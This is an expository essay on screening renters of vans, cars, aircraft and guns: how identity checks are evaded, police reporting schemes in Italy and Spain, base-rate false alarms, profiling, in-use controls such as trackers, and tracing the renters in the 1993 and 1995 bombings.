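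Repeating a check also makes a mistake more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a face check wrongly rejects a genuine rider once in a thousand attempts. A rider checked on 250 days a year would have about a one in five chance of being wrongly rejected at least once. Uber Eats has settled a discrimination claim from a driver over facial recognition. Riders told researchers for the University of Birmingham's *Crackdown on ‘illegal work’* that platforms suspended them without an explanation or a way to appeal. A false alarm can do far more harm to a person who depends on the account for a living than to a tourist who is refused a car.

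Governments have begun to hold platforms and people who help illegal workers more responsible for account sharing. Since 1 October 2026, British right-to-work duties have covered online matching services, which Brightmine's *Expanded right to work checks regime* broadly equates with gig work. Penalties can reach £45,000 per worker for a first breach and £60,000 for a repeat, according to the law firm Howes Percival. AsiaOne's *5 charged over alleged illegal food delivery services* (2026) reports that Singapore prosecutors charged two foreign riders in November 2026 with working without valid passes, and three Singaporeans with abetting such offences. The threat of prosecution could deter a lender who has given a real name and address, but would do little about an account that a fraudster opened with a stolen identity.

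### Five ways around the check

An intruder can also take over an honest customer's account. Brustein describes attackers who tried lists of email addresses and passwords on car-sharing services, then used the accounts they got into to rent cars. Criminals can also buy this kind of access. *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (2020) studied a market where stolen user profiles typically cost about $5. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) describes another, Genesis Market, whose customers could enter accounts that the victim had already logged in to. The rental firm checked the honest customer at sign-up, so its records will name the victim as the renter.

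Hijacking and the other kinds of evasion defeat different steps:

| Evasion | What the firm gets wrong | Step it defeats | What may still catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged papers | The document is false | Inspecting the document | Asking the issuer |
| Stolen identity | The details belong to someone who never agreed | Document and background checks | Comparing the face with the issuer's photograph |
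| Lent identity | The real holder passes, then hands over the access | Every check at sign-up | Repeated face checks during use |
| Shell company | The company exists but its owner is hidden | Registration and payment checks | Identifying the beneficial owner from documents |
| Hijacked account | An intruder uses an honest customer's account | Every check at sign-up | A new face check, or an alert about a strange device |

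Real schemes mix these. The man who collected $375,000 in rent used stolen details and forged licence images to open accounts, then handed the accounts to other people. Checking the photograph with the licence issuer could have stopped him at sign-up, and a later face check might have caught the people using the accounts.

### Keeping the answer without the document

Stricter checks leave firms holding more copies of people's documents, and some of those copies leak. *Malware Finances and Operations* also examined Database Market, a criminal site that sold private datasets, including photographs of driving licences, alongside logins for services such as PayPal. Unlike a password, a date of birth or a face can't be changed after it leaks. A thief can use a leaked licence to pass another rental firm's document check, so a firm that collects a copy from every customer to catch a few impostors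 may end up enabling more of them.

Firms can avoid much of this by having someone else do the check and report only the result. Analysys Mason's *The UK’s new age verification law could benefit mobile network operators* describes one such age check, in which the customer enters a mobile number and a one-time password, and the phone network returns "yes", "no" or "inconclusive". The customer uploads no document, so the website has none to lose. The check is also often cheaper than matching a photo ID.

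The phone network still holds personal data, and it checks the person registered to the number, who may have lent the phone to someone else. If the check is inconclusive, the customer may have to upload a document after all. A rental firm that receives only a "yes" also has no name to give the police after a crime. The firm could instead keep a reference number, and the checking company could keep the identity behind it and release it only on a lawful request.

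A bare "yes" also wouldn't stop one person from opening eighty accounts. To prevent that, the checking company could give the rental firm a code for each customer that never changes at that firm but is different at every other firm. The rental firm could then spot duplicates, and someone who stole its records couldn't use the codes to track customers across firms. But the firms couldn't match their customers either, so they couldn't add up orders that someone had split between them.

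## Judging whether the renter is a danger

Confirming a customer's identity helps a firm know whom to look for after a crime, but not whether the customer is likely to commit one. To judge that, someone can check whether the customer is on a police list, look for warning signs in their record or behaviour, or ask what the vehicle is for and consider whether the answer is believable.

These checks can easily give different results. Khuram Butt was under investigation when he hired the van for the London Bridge attack, so a list check could have found him. But if he behaved like an ordinary customer, as the BVRLA says past attackers did, the staff had nothing to notice. Different people also have to do the checks, because the police won't show a rental clerk their list of terrorism suspects, and only the clerk sees how the customer behaves.

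### Checking names against police lists

After the inquest into the Westminster Bridge attack, the BVRLA (2019), which represents the British rental industry, told the coroner that firms were willing to share customer data in bulk so that the authorities could check it against their records on crime and terrorism. It warned that this would need legal safeguards and considerable resources. The UK's voluntary code for rental firms does not include the offer. The Department for Transport's 2026 version still asks firms to share data when the police request it, so the police must already suspect someone or be investigating a crime.

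By a rough estimate, the police could cope with the alerts. In 2018, MI5 and the police had about 3,000 current "subjects of interest" and 20,000 former ones, according to the BVRLA. The UK's 66 million or so residents made 15.5 million vehicle hires a year. If the subjects hired vehicles at the same rate, current subjects would trigger about two alerts a day, and former subjects would bring the total to about 15. Nearly all of these hires would be harmless, but an officer who already knows the suspect could judge that much better than a clerk.

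Italy and Spain already require vehicle rental firms to report who their customers are. Italy's rule is in article 17 of the *Decreto-legge 4 ottobre 2018, n. 113*, a decree-law that the Polizia di Stato (the national police) publishes on its reporting site. Firms must send the police the details on the customer's identity document before handing over the vehicle. A police computer compares these details with records kept for preventing terrorism and alerts a police unit if it finds a possible match, so the rental clerk doesn't have to judge whether the customer is dangerous.

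Spain's *Real Decreto 933/2021*, from the Ministerio del Interior (the interior ministry), also covers hotels and online platforms. It requires a much longer list of data for each vehicle hire, including the drivers' home addresses and phone numbers, the payment card number, the mileage and any available GPS data.

| | Italy | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Current system began | November 2021 | December 2024 |
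| Deadline for the report | Before handover | Within 24 hours of the booking, and again within 24 hours of the start |
| Customers covered | Private individuals | Individuals and companies |
| Purpose | Terrorism, and since April 2025 organised crime | Preventing and investigating crime, especially terrorism and organised crime |
| Storage | Up to seven days | Three years at the firm, plus a copy at the ministry |

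The deadlines matter because some attackers use the vehicle within hours. Butt hired his van and attacked on the same day, so under the Spanish rules the firm could lawfully have reported him after the attack. The BVRLA notes that the vehicles used in the Westminster and Finsbury Park attacks had been on hire for several days beforehand. A report within 24 hours would therefore have given the police time to act if the men's names had triggered an alert.

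Reporting before handover is harder for firms. When the Italian trade body ANIASA asked the government to revise the decree, it objected that handing over a van takes about 20 minutes, which gives the police time to check, but someone hiring a car wants it immediately. ANIASA (2025) told its members that the reporting system was already struggling with the volume of data. Failing to report carried no penalty for more than three years, until a decree of April 2025 introduced up to three months' detention or a fine of up to €206. Hires by companies remain exempt, so a customer with a shell company can avoid the check.

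By late 2024, the Spanish system had helped the interior ministry find 18,584 people who were the subject of police notices, according to the local news site Noudiari. That is a substantial result for a list check, but the police already knew of these people, and the figure doesn't measure how many attacks the system prevented. It also combines hotel and vehicle data, and the reporting businesses included 61,540 hotels and other accommodation providers and 1,720 vehicle rental firms. ANIASA's circular gives no comparable count of alerts or arrests for Italy.

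### Vetting foreign flight students

A flight student rents an aircraft, usually with an instructor on board. The student returns it after each lesson but keeps the ability to fly, so a check after the training is too late.

Several of the hijackers of 11 September 2001 had trained at US flight schools. Later that year, Congress passed a law requiring the government to vet foreign students before a school could train them. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has run the vetting since 2004. Under an earlier version of the rules, a school could start lessons if the government missed its vetting deadline, according to TSA's *Flight Training Security Program* (2024).

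According to GAO's *General Aviation Security* (2012), TSA checked applicants' fingerprints against criminal records, compared their names with the government's database of known and suspected terrorists, and looked for past immigration violations. About 116,000 foreigners applied between fiscal years 2006 and 2011, and TSA denied 107 training requests, roughly one for every 1,100 applicants. The reasons included national security, criminal offences and immigration violations, but GAO's public report omits the number of denials for each. Some of the 107 may therefore have posed no danger, and the total excludes anyone the vetting deterred from applying.

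GAO also looked for people who had missed the vetting. It took the records of 25,599 foreigners who had applied for a first US pilot's licence and asked TSA to check them against its own database. Some had never applied for vetting, and others had applied but never received approval. The public report leaves out the exact numbers. TSA did check all licence holders against the terrorist database, but only after they had learned to fly.

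In 2010, police near Boston stopped the owner of a flight school for a traffic violation and discovered that he was in the country illegally. He held a licence to fly cargo aircraft, but TSA had never vetted him. TSA had approved 25 of the school's foreign students. Eight had entered the country illegally, and 17 had overstayed their permitted time, 16 of them before TSA approved their training. Breaking immigration rules is weak evidence that someone is planning an attack, although three of the six pilots and leaders of the 2001 attacks had also been in the country illegally. It is more worrying that TSA approved people without knowing their current immigration status.

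The pilots' association AOPA defended the schools, saying they supplied the required documents and trained foreign students only after the government gave permission. If that is right, most of the fault lay in how agencies shared information, and stricter checks by the schools would have changed little.

TSA then automated much of the matching. By September 2013, it was comparing new pilots' licences with its vetting records every month and asking schools to explain any gaps. GAO reports that most of these investigations ended without action, often for innocent reasons, such as students holding dual citizenship or never having trained. An earlier search for students who had overstayed found 142 possible cases. Immigration officers narrowed these to 22 and made three arrests.

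Since 2024, an approved student has been able to train for up to five years without reapplying, while TSA keeps checking for new information (TSA, 2024). This is cheaper for the student than applying separately for each course, and the continued checks can catch somebody who becomes a suspect after approval. But the security vetting covers only foreigners, and a US citizen only has to prove citizenship to the school.

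### Clean records in New Orleans and Las Vegas

On New Year's Day 2025, a man drove a Ford pickup into a crowd on Bourbon Street in New Orleans and killed 14 people. The same day, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and its driver died. The FBI found no definitive link between the two incidents. Both men had rented their vehicles through Turo, a platform on which private owners rent out their cars.

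Turo gives every customer a risk score built from more than 50 internal and external data sources. Two days after the attacks, its chief executive, Haddad (2025), said that both men had valid driving licences and clean criminal records. One had been honourably discharged from the US military, and the other was serving in the special forces. According to Axios' *What to know about Turo* (2025), a company spokesperson argued that nobody, including traditional rental firms and the police, would have flagged them.

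This defence is convincing as far as the men's records go. A record shows what somebody has been caught doing, and a person who has never been arrested can still carry out a first attack. A group can also choose a member with a clean record to hire the vehicle. Military service probably makes a customer look more reliable, if it affects a score at all.

It is harder to judge how well the score itself worked. Claims Journal (2025) reports that Turo did not answer Bloomberg's questions about how the two men had scored. According to KSL's *Drivers in New Year's Day fatal car incidents had no red flags*, Haddad said in a television interview that there had been no "red flags". Either the score failed to identify the men as dangerous, or Turo rented to them despite poor scores.

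Turo also uses the score to set rental fees, according to EMARKETER's *Deadly incidents involving Turo vehicles expose limitations of relying on safety algorithms*, which criticised the company for relying on the score alone. Turo has many past cases from which to learn what a likely thief looks like. Haddad says that fewer than 0.10% of 27 million trips ended in a serious incident, such as a theft, which still allows for up to 27,000 incidents. But two attacks are far too few for a computer program to learn what an attacker looks like, especially when both men resembled good customers.

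The American Prospect (2026) also criticises Turo for having unclear criteria for approving customers and for letting them collect cars without meeting the owner, so that nobody has to compare the customer with the licence photograph in person. Mike Cerasa, whose law firm is suing Turo's insurer over the New Orleans attack, calls the business model "intentionally designed to be hands off and uninvolved". Michael Durso, a New York legislator, worried that people might rent without a valid licence or let someone else drive.

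These are good reasons to check identity more carefully, and doing so might prevent thefts. As far as anyone has reported, though, both attackers used their real identities, so it would not have stopped them. Meeting them would at least have given the owners a chance to notice any odd behaviour.

In his statement, Haddad promised that Turo would consult national security and counterterrorism experts, but he announced no new checks. More than a year later, The American Prospect reported that owners could still let renters pick up cars without meeting them.

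### Why a good test flags mostly harmless people

Even a score that recognised most attackers would mostly flag harmless customers, because attackers are so rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that attackers make 10 out of 10 million hires, and that a test flags 90% of the attackers' hires and 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 9 hires by attackers and about 100,000 harmless ones. No rental firm has a test known to be nearly this good at finding attackers.

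The test flags 9 of the 10 attackers and 1% of the other 9,999,990 customers, which is about 100,000 people. A clerk who refused everyone flagged would turn away about 11,000 harmless people for each attacker stopped.

The same calculation works for any kind of misuse. If *p* is the share of customers who are dangerous, *s* the share of them that the test catches, and *f* the share of harmless customers that it wrongly flags, then:

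share of flagged customers who are dangerous = (*p* × *s*) ÷ (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

With the same test and the same number of hires, the result depends heavily on how common the misuse is:

| Dangerous customers in 10 million hires | Caught | False alarms | Dangerous share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (one in a million) | 9 | 100,000 | 0.009% |
| 10,000 (one in 1,000) | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
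| 100,000 (one in 100) | 90,000 | 99,000 | 48% |
| 1,000,000 (one in 10) | 900,000 | 90,000 | 91% |

The second row is close to the upper limit Haddad gives for serious incidents on Turo. A score that is useless for finding terrorists can therefore still be useful against thieves, particularly if a flag leads to an extra identity check or a larger deposit instead of a refusal. Misuse can also be rare in general but common at a particular time and place. During the car2go fraud in Chicago, a flag on a new account there was probably much more likely to be right than in an ordinary week.

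For half of the flagged customers to be attackers in the one-in-a-million case, the test could raise only 9 false alarms in 10 million hires, about 11,000 times fewer than the 1% test raises. Catching the tenth attacker would barely change that share, so improving the test mostly means reducing false alarms.

A second check can do some of this. If it were as accurate as the first but made unrelated mistakes, it would leave about 8 attackers among 1,000 flagged people. But the mistakes are usually related. An attacker with a clean record is likely to pass every check that depends on records, and a harmless customer who shares a suspect's name and date of birth may fail several of them.

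The expense and harm of screening also depend on what happens to the people who are flagged. At the wage assumed earlier, a twenty-minute conversation with each of the 100,000 would cost about £500,000. An industry handling 10 million hires could afford this, but staff would have to identify the 9 attackers among the 100,000 people they spoke to. Refusing everyone flagged would take less staff time but do far more harm to customers.

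### Asking what the vehicle is for

The UK's voluntary scheme gives some weight to conversations with renters because they can reveal things that no record contains. The Department for Transport's *Rental Vehicle Security Scheme guidance and code of practice* (2018) set out ten requirements. Besides the customer checks, staff training, security equipment and data sharing already described, they included naming a security contact, supporting police campaigns, training staff in data protection and removing company logos before selling a vehicle.

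The guidance included a form for recording why a customer wanted a van. It also suggested training staff to find the most suitable vehicle for each customer, because this might reveal suspicious behaviour. If a customer says he is moving one armchair but insists on the heaviest van, the clerk has a natural reason to ask more. This approach also gives honest customers better service.

The US Truck Renting and Leasing Association gives its members similar advice, which the BVRLA summarises. The association expects attackers to hide their intentions but thinks staff may spot contradictions in what they say. It also recommends keeping a calendar of rallies, sports events and other large gatherings. The New York police run a programme called Operation Nexus, in which a detective visits a business, explains why terrorists might want what it offers and leaves a list of warning signs for that trade.

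This kind of vigilance has worked for chemicals. In 2007, a suspicious purchase of hydrogen peroxide helped lead to the arrest of three men suspected of planning bombings in Germany. Hydrogen peroxide has ordinary uses, such as bleaching hair, but the quantity and strength of an order can be hard to explain by those uses. But a van hired for an attack can be identical to one hired to move house, and a renter can easily lie about moving house to a clerk who can't check the story in a few minutes.

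A clerk who notices something suspicious must also act on it. Firms in the shell company experiment often failed to do so when a customer looked corrupt. Reporting a customer risks an argument and a lost sale, and the customer will almost always turn out to be harmless. Written questions help a little because the clerk can say that everyone has to answer them.

The scheme has always been voluntary. The BVRLA, the trade body, had asked for a compulsory one, with minimum standards for every rental firm. In the 2018 version, a firm that wanted to join had to complete a security plan, sign a declaration and accept that the department might audit it. If it couldn't show that it met the code, it could lose its place on the register. The BVRLA says that since January 2020 it has monitored compliance for the government and its rental members have joined the scheme automatically.

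This quickly gave the scheme a wide membership, but it left the industry's own association to check its members. Firms outside the association can ignore the code. Hundreds of smaller firms rent out vehicles in the UK, and both large and small companies have supplied vehicles used in terrorist-related attacks.

In April 2026, the Department for Transport published a revised version with separate codes for face-to-face rentals, car clubs and peer-to-peer platforms. Car clubs and platforms should now compare a selfie with the licence, or use an official licence-checking code, before giving a new customer access to a vehicle. They should also review customers' identities at least once a year. Peer-to-peer platforms should also check owners' identities and warn them about the risks of leaving keys in a collection box.

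These measures address several of the complaints about Turo, but they would not have stopped either of the New Year's Day attackers from renting. The extra questions about commercial vehicles apply only to face-to-face rentals, so someone who books a van through an app may never have to explain what it is for. An app could easily include the question, but a typed answer gives staff less evidence to judge than a conversation does, and a liar can take his time writing it.

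Neither version of the guidance reports how many customers firms have refused or reported to the police, or how many of those reports proved useful. Monitoring compliance can show that a firm trains its staff and fills in the forms, but not that the questions help staff identify dangerous customers. In covert tests like GAO's, some testers could give contradictory stories when trying to hire a van while others gave ordinary ones, and the department could compare how often staff reported each group. This would show whether staff notice contradictions, but not whether real attackers contradict themselves.

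### When suspicion falls on a group

Clerks told to look for anything suspicious may end up judging customers by their accent, religion or nationality. A computer score that uses postcodes or names can have the same effect, even if nobody intended it. Critics of profiling object that almost everyone it flags is innocent, and that it flags the same people again and again. Getting the same questions at every counter is worse than losing a few minutes to one random check, because the customer learns that the firm regards people like him as a threat.

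Defenders of profiling reply that if one group commits more attacks, checking it first makes better use of limited time. Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that one group makes 5% of the 10 million hires but includes half of the attackers. Testing only that group would catch 4 or 5 attackers and flag about 5,000 harmless people. That is roughly 1,100 harmless people for each attacker caught, about a tenth of the rate from testing everybody. But more than 99.9% of the people flagged would be innocent, all of them would belong to one group, and the test would miss the five attackers outside it.

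Choosing which group to watch can also be hard. The Finsbury Park attacker of 2017 drove at Muslims outside a mosque a little over two weeks after Islamist attackers struck London Bridge. A clerk who had learned from London Bridge to watch for young Muslim men would have paid less attention to him. The New Year's Day attackers had military records that would have reassured many people. A group of attackers that knows what staff look for can also send somebody who doesn't fit the profile.

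A common approach is to judge customers by what they do instead of who they are. Contradictory answers or an attempt to modify the vehicle are better grounds for suspicion than a foreign passport. But a clerk may interpret the same behaviour as nervousness in one customer and impatience in another. Asking fixed questions and recording the answers leaves less room for interpretation, and lets a manager check later whether staff treated similar customers alike.

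Another answer is to check everyone, as Italy and Spain do. The clerk then no longer chooses whom to check, but the checks intrude on millions of people whom nobody suspects, and any bias in the police list remains. *Las obligaciones de registro documental e información sobre hospedaje y alquiler* (Corral Sastre, 2024) examines whether the Spanish decree is compatible with European data protection law, which requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. According to the hotel association CEHAT (2026), which wants the government to repeal the decree, the European Commission announced on 4 June 2026 that it would open infringement proceedings against Spain over it. The Italian system is easier to defend on data protection grounds because it asks for less information and the police can keep it for only a week.

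False alarms still happen when everyone is checked, and the harm they do depends largely on how the authorities treat the people involved. In early 2025, Krisztian Riez, a Canadian, rented a minivan through Turo to pick up a friend from an airport in Montana. US border officers found traces of fentanyl in it. They searched his belongings, background and social media for a few hours before deciding that he was not a smuggler, The American Prospect reports. He had done nothing suspicious, and no check on him as a customer could have prevented the false alarm, because the evidence was in the vehicle.

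Rules can also limit what firms do with a warning. Italian rental firms share a customer database run by ANIASA, but they may not use it to profile customers, refuse service or charge higher prices. They can look someone up only after that person has asked to hire a vehicle. This protects people from a blacklist they may not know about, but it also prevents a firm from refusing a customer based on what the database shows, even when the firm has good reason to distrust them.

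## Controlling equipment during the hire and tracing it afterwards

A rental firm that can't tell which customers are dangerous can still limit what any of them do with its equipment. A speed limiter caps a lorry's speed whoever is driving, and a crane operator can refuse to swing a load over a crowd without knowing why the customer wants it there. These controls don't require anyone to predict what the customer intends, so a clean record doesn't help a customer get past them. Their main weakness is that the owner often notices a problem too late to act.

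### What the owner can see and stop

| Control | What the owner sees | How fast the owner can act | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision by the owner's staff | The work itself | Seconds | The supervisor is looking elsewhere, or has no time to react |
| Operator training card | That a named person passed a test | Only before the machine starts | Someone else uses the machine, or the trained person means harm |
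| Location tracking | Position, and often speed | Minutes, if somebody is watching | The journey looks normal, or the customer disables the tracker |
| Speed limiter | Nothing, unless there is also a tracker | At once, automatically | The permitted speed is still dangerous |
| Remote shut-off | Whether the vehicle received the command | Seconds or minutes after deciding | The owner doesn't know which vehicle to stop, or it has no signal |

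Supervision shows the owner the most about how the equipment is used, but it is expensive. At the £15 an hour assumed earlier, watching a customer for an eight-hour day would cost £120, on a van hire that earns the firm £8. Supervision makes more sense when the equipment is valuable or unusually dangerous, or when one employee can watch several customers at once.

Lifting equipment is dangerous mostly because people use it badly. Many British building sites therefore ask for a PAL Card from anyone operating a powered platform that lifts workers to a height. The International Powered Access Federation, a trade body, issues the card to people who pass a theory test and a practical one. The card lists the types of machine they have trained on and expires after five years. British law requires employers to train people who use these machines, but doesn't require this card. Some machines have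 a card reader and won't start without a valid card, so the reader repeats the check every time somebody switches the machine on. A worker can still lend the card to a colleague, and a trained operator who wants to hurt someone will pass the check. The card is meant to prevent accidents, which are far more common than attacks.

A tracker reports where a vehicle is and often how fast it is going. The firm can set an alert for a vehicle that leaves a permitted area, much as some drone makers have limited where their aircraft can fly. Tracking helps against theft because a stolen car stays missing for hours or days and often ends up somewhere unusual. But a van on its way to an attack looks like any other van in traffic. At 30 miles an hour it covers about 800 metres in a minute, so a tracker that reports once a minute might show it approaching a crowded street and then already past it. Trackers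 also record where harmless customers sleep, worship and see a doctor.

A speed limiter works without anyone watching. European rules require one on lorries over 3.5 tonnes, but allow speeds of up to 90 km/h (56 mph), and a lorry can kill pedestrians at half that speed. Firms that hire out electric scooters often lower the top speed automatically when a scooter enters a busy pedestrian area. Automatic braking may be more promising for large vehicles. When an attacker drove a hijacked lorry into a Berlin Christmas market in 2016, German media reported that its braking system had stopped it after 70 to 80 metres. The brakes worked without anyone having to recognise the driver as an attacker, though this is a single case.

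Remote shut-off only helps if the owner knows which vehicle to stop, and car2go had trouble working that out in Chicago. Cutting the power of a moving vehicle could cause a crash, so firms often set the system only to prevent the engine from restarting. The command may then have no effect until the driver next stops. A mistaken shut-off can strand an innocent customer beside a motorway at night. Someone without authorization can also use the system. In 2010, according to police in Austin, Texas, a former employee of a car dealership used a colleague's login to disable more than 100 customers' cars.

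To prevent harm, an owner has to notice, decide and act before the customer has finished. That is realistic when a thief keeps the car for days. But an attack with a vehicle can be over in less than a minute, so the controls most likely to help work automatically or are applied by the owner before handing over the keys.

### Guns hired at shooting ranges

Shooting ranges supervise their customers more closely than almost any other hire business, but some people have still killed themselves there with guns they had hired. Staff who can correct a careless customer may not have time to stop a deliberate act. Some US ranges have therefore changed their rules on who may hire a gun.

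Barber, Walters and colleagues (2020), in *Suicides at Shooting Ranges*, examined 63,710 firearm suicides in 16 states between 2004 and 2015, using a US government database that combines death certificates with police and coroner reports. They searched the written summaries for phrases such as "gun range", then read the matches to pick out deaths at ranges open to the public. They found 118, or about one in 540. At that rate, about 35 people a year would die this way nationwide.

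| | Yes | No | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person had hired the gun from the range | 78 | 13 | 27 |
| The person had come alone | 104 | 7 | 7 |

Hired guns therefore account for 86% of the cases in which the records identify the gun's owner, and 66% of all cases. The study doesn't report how many people both came alone and hired a gun, but these counts imply that at least 64 of the 118, or 54%, did. That figure depends partly on the researchers' assumption that people were alone if a detailed summary mentioned no companion. The study also doesn't explain why its breakdown by age and sex covers 128 deaths instead of 118.

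Many of these people seem to have gone to a range because they had no gun of their own. About a fifth lived in states where few households own guns, compared with 6% of all people who died by firearm suicide. In the few summaries that gave a reason for choosing a range, the person typically did not own a gun and wanted access to one.

Some ranges refuse to hire a gun to a newcomer who arrives alone without proof of firearms training. Others ask new customers for a reference from someone who can vouch for their mental stability, and a large retail chain in Florida stopped hiring out guns altogether. Staff can easily see whether a customer has come alone, so the rule about lone newcomers doesn't require them to judge anyone's state of mind. The records mentioned mental illness, substance abuse, or earlier suicidal thoughts or attempts for 62% of the people who died, but a clerk has no access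 to that history.

Nobody appears to have tested whether these rules work. Barber and colleagues say the rules could prevent most of the deaths, because most fit the pattern, but they did not compare ranges that had the rules with ranges that didn't. Such a comparison would be difficult. The US has more than 7,000 public ranges, so at 35 deaths a year an average range would have one about every 200 years. Without a rule, 1,000 ranges would have only about five deaths a year between them, so researchers would need several years of data to detect even a halving.

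The true number of deaths may be higher. A newspaper that went through coroners' records in three California counties found a rate 2.4 times as high, which could reflect a regional difference or cases the text search missed. Barber and colleagues also had no figures on how many people use ranges, so they could not estimate how many harmless customers a rule would turn away.

A companion isn't a guarantee of safety. Seven of the 118 had come with somebody, and Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Suicides at gun ranges have prompted rules changes* followed the deaths of two people together at a Massachusetts range. Someone whom a range refuses may also look for another way. But suicidal crises often pass. Barber and colleagues cite a review which found that more than 90% of people who had attempted suicide did not later die by suicide. A delay can therefore save a life, whereas an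 attacker who has planned for months may simply try again the next day. (Anyone having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988 in the US, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland, at any hour.)

### From the wreckage to the rental counter

Even if a firm's controls fail, its records may help police find the person responsible. Vehicles are easier to trace than most hired equipment because manufacturers mark each one with a unique vehicle identification number (VIN). Investigators who find the number can learn which firm owned the vehicle, and the firm can look up who had hired it.

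On 23 February 1993, Mohammed Salameh hired a van from a Ryder truck dealership in Jersey City, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Salameh* (1998). Three days later, he and his co-conspirators used it to bomb the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people and injuring more than a thousand. The 9/11 Memorial's *1993 World Trade Center Bombing Investigation* reports that on 28 February investigators found fragments of a vehicle that had exploded from the inside. Two of the fragments bore the vehicle identification number, which the FBI traced to the dealership.

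The FBI says Salameh had reported the van stolen the day before the attack. A theft report gives a renter an innocent explanation for what happens to the vehicle next. His might have worked for longer if he had stayed away, but he kept returning to the dealership to ask for his $400 deposit. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that FBI agents posing as staff haggled with him, gave him $200 and arrested him at a nearby bus stop. The arrest was on 4 March, the day before he planned to leave the country. The telephone number he had written on the rental agreement gave investigators further leads.

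The records were less useful against those who had not signed anything. Three other conspirators fled immediately after the bombing. Egyptian authorities caught one before the trial, but the other two were still at large when it took place, including Ramzi Yousef, who had assembled the group.

On 19 April 1995, a bomb in another Ryder truck killed 168 people at a federal building in Oklahoma City. The truck's rear axle housing landed about 175 metres from the crater with part of the VIN still legible. According to the Oklahoma City National Memorial's *Rear Axle Housing with Partial VIN*, a police technician copied down the number. Investigators traced it through the National Insurance Crime Bureau, an insurers' organisation, to a truck hired in Junction City, Kansas.

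The trace took at most a day or so, and possibly only hours. The FBI's *Oklahoma City Bombing* dates the discovery of the axle to 20 April. But Eldon Elliott, who ran the body shop that had hired out the truck, testified that a Ryder vice-president called him about the truck on the afternoon of the 19th, about six hours after the explosion. An FBI agent arrived about 45 minutes later.

### What the false name hid in 1995

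The customer had called himself Bob Kling, and almost everything else he told the shop was useless for finding him. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *OKC Bombing Trial Transcript* (1997) describes the hire. He showed a driving licence in Kling's name with a South Dakota address, but the final contract gave an address in Omaha. He paid $280.32 in cash, so there was no card to trace. The booking computer wouldn't continue without a telephone number, so the record contained the shop's own. The renter's telephone number had helped investigators in 1993, but requiring one doesn't help them trace a renter if staff can enter any number.

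Despite the false name, investigators could still learn when and where he had collected the truck. Staff described him, an artist drew him, and agents took the sketch around the town. The FBI (1995) interviewed the owner of a local motel on 20 and 21 April. She had no guest called Kling in her records, but a man with a Ryder truck had stayed there under the name of Tim McVeigh.

McVeigh was already in jail. A state trooper had stopped him 90 minutes after the bombing because his car had no number plate, and had arrested him for carrying a concealed weapon. On 21 April, FBI agents searched for his name and found him there. The false name had delayed them by less than two days, largely because he hadn't used it at the motel. Although the trooper made the arrest, the rental record led investigators to connect McVeigh with the bomb.

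Relying on people's memories also caused trouble. A second sketch from the rental shop showed a supposed accomplice, later known as John Doe No. 2. Salon (2001) reported that the FBI concluded a witness had confused McVeigh's visit with that of Todd Bunting, an innocent soldier who hired a truck the next day. The Oklahoma City National Memorial puts Bunting's visit on the day before McVeigh's. Elliott also testified that he had glimpsed a second man in the office. According to the Memorial's *FBI Sketch of John Doe #2*, 15,664 of the investigation's 43,450 leads, or 36%, came from the John Doe drawings, and most leads were dead ends. A photograph taken at the counter could have spared investigators much of this work.

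The contract was more reliable than witnesses' memories on dates. The motel owner believed that McVeigh had arrived with the truck on Sunday 16 April, but the shop's computer printed the contract at 4:19pm on the Monday. Investigators didn't ask Elliott to pick the renter out from photographs until 8 June, more than seven weeks after he last saw the man.

Neither rental record prevented a bombing, and it is hard to see how either could have done so alone. McVeigh's truck was not due back until 21 April, two days after the attack, so a late return could not have warned anyone. A modern tracker would have shown the truck heading south when it was booked for Omaha, to the north, but this might not have looked suspicious, because McVeigh had asked for two extra days and people moving house make detours. Checking his South Dakota licence with the issuing authority might have exposed the false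 name before the shop handed over the keys.

### When the owner has to pay

Checks, trackers and careful records cost a rental firm money, but much of the benefit goes to the public. Making the firm liable for harm its customers do is one way to give it a reason to prevent that harm.

In US law, negligent entrustment means supplying something to a person who the supplier knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. The standard example is a clerk who hands car keys to an obviously drunk customer. If the customer then hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue the driver and can also sue the rental firm for its own carelessness. But the pedestrian must show that the firm knew or had reason to know of the danger, and that the customer's unfitness led to the injury.

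Some states, such as New York, used to go further and make a vehicle's owner pay for injuries negligently caused by anyone driving it with permission, even if the owner had done nothing wrong. Since 2005, the federal Graves Amendment has protected rental and leasing firms from this liability unless the firm itself was negligent or committed a crime. States can still require firms to carry a minimum amount of insurance. Someone injured by a hired vehicle who sues the rental firm now usually has to prove negligent entrustment, poor maintenance or some other fault on the firm's part.

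It is hard to prove that a shop had reason to know what a customer was planning if he seemed ordinary, as McVeigh did. He paid the whole bill in advance, refused insurance after Elliott warned that he would have to pay for any damage, and stayed indoors while Elliott inspected the truck. In hindsight, he looks like a man who didn't expect to return it. But he said that he was a good driver who drove large army trucks at Fort Riley, and Elliott told the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado that about three-quarters of his customers came in wearing military clothes.

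Courts have been reluctant to hold suppliers liable for crimes like this. Victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued ICI Explosives, which they said had made the fertiliser in the bomb. In 1998, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case, partly because the company could not have been expected to foresee such a crime.

Courts also don't necessarily require a firm to look for hidden dangers. In *Flores v. Enterprise Rent-A-Car* (2010), a California appeals court held that the firm had no duty to search a customer's electronic driving record before renting him a car. A firm that makes the required checks at the counter may therefore gain little legal protection from more thorough ones.

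Two recent cases show that a ride-hailing company's liability for its drivers depends heavily on the rule a court applies. In Georgia, a passenger whom a Lyft driver had shot sued the company for negligence, claiming that it had broken a statute. He lost on appeal because Lyft had followed the state's rule on background checks, according to the legal news service Mealey's (*11th Circuit Affirms Judgment For Lyft In Negligence Suit Over Shooting*, 2026). In North Carolina, a judge ruled that Uber was a "common carrier", a business that offers transport to the public and has special duties to its passengers. This made Uber liable for the driver's conduct, so the jury only had to decide whether the driver had attacked the passenger, Fortune (2026) reports. The jury awarded $5,000, and Uber said it would appeal. Florida and Texas exempt ride-hailing companies from this kind of liability.

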